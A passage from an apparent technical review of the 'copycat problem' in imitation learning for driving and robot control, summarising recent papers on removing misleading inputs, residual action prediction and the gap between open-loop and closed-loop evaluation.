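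Other recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) presents a closed-loop simulator and benchmark for detecting it. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an entry in a closed-loop driving contest, adds a separate braking system for when the learned policy fails to slow down. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and note that researchers still disagree about whether the cause is misleading clues, such as the previous action, or feedback that carries a policy into situations its training data never covered.

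Many remedies remove the clue. Some researchers hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) has a network predict how the action will differ from the previous one. Guo and colleagues found a case where removing an input was enough. They trained a small module to correct a robot's actions by learning the difference between a human operator's action and the robot's intended action. They prove that if the module also receives the intended action as an input, its task becomes equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. That is far too hard for a small module with little data. Without that input, two hours of human corrections raised a robot's success rate at plugging in a connector from 10.0% to 53.3%.

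Removing information can also make a policy fail, and an open-loop test may miss the problem. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a robot-arm policy that received camera images and instructions but not the arm's position. On recorded demonstrations, its error was 0.93 to 1.03 times that of the full policy, which also received the position. When it controlled the arm, its success rate on one set of tasks was 18.2%, compared with 99.6% for the full policy. When the researchers restarted its failed attempts from just before the robot grasped the object, the full policy succeeded in 94.4% of them, and the policy without the arm's position succeeded in 5.6%.
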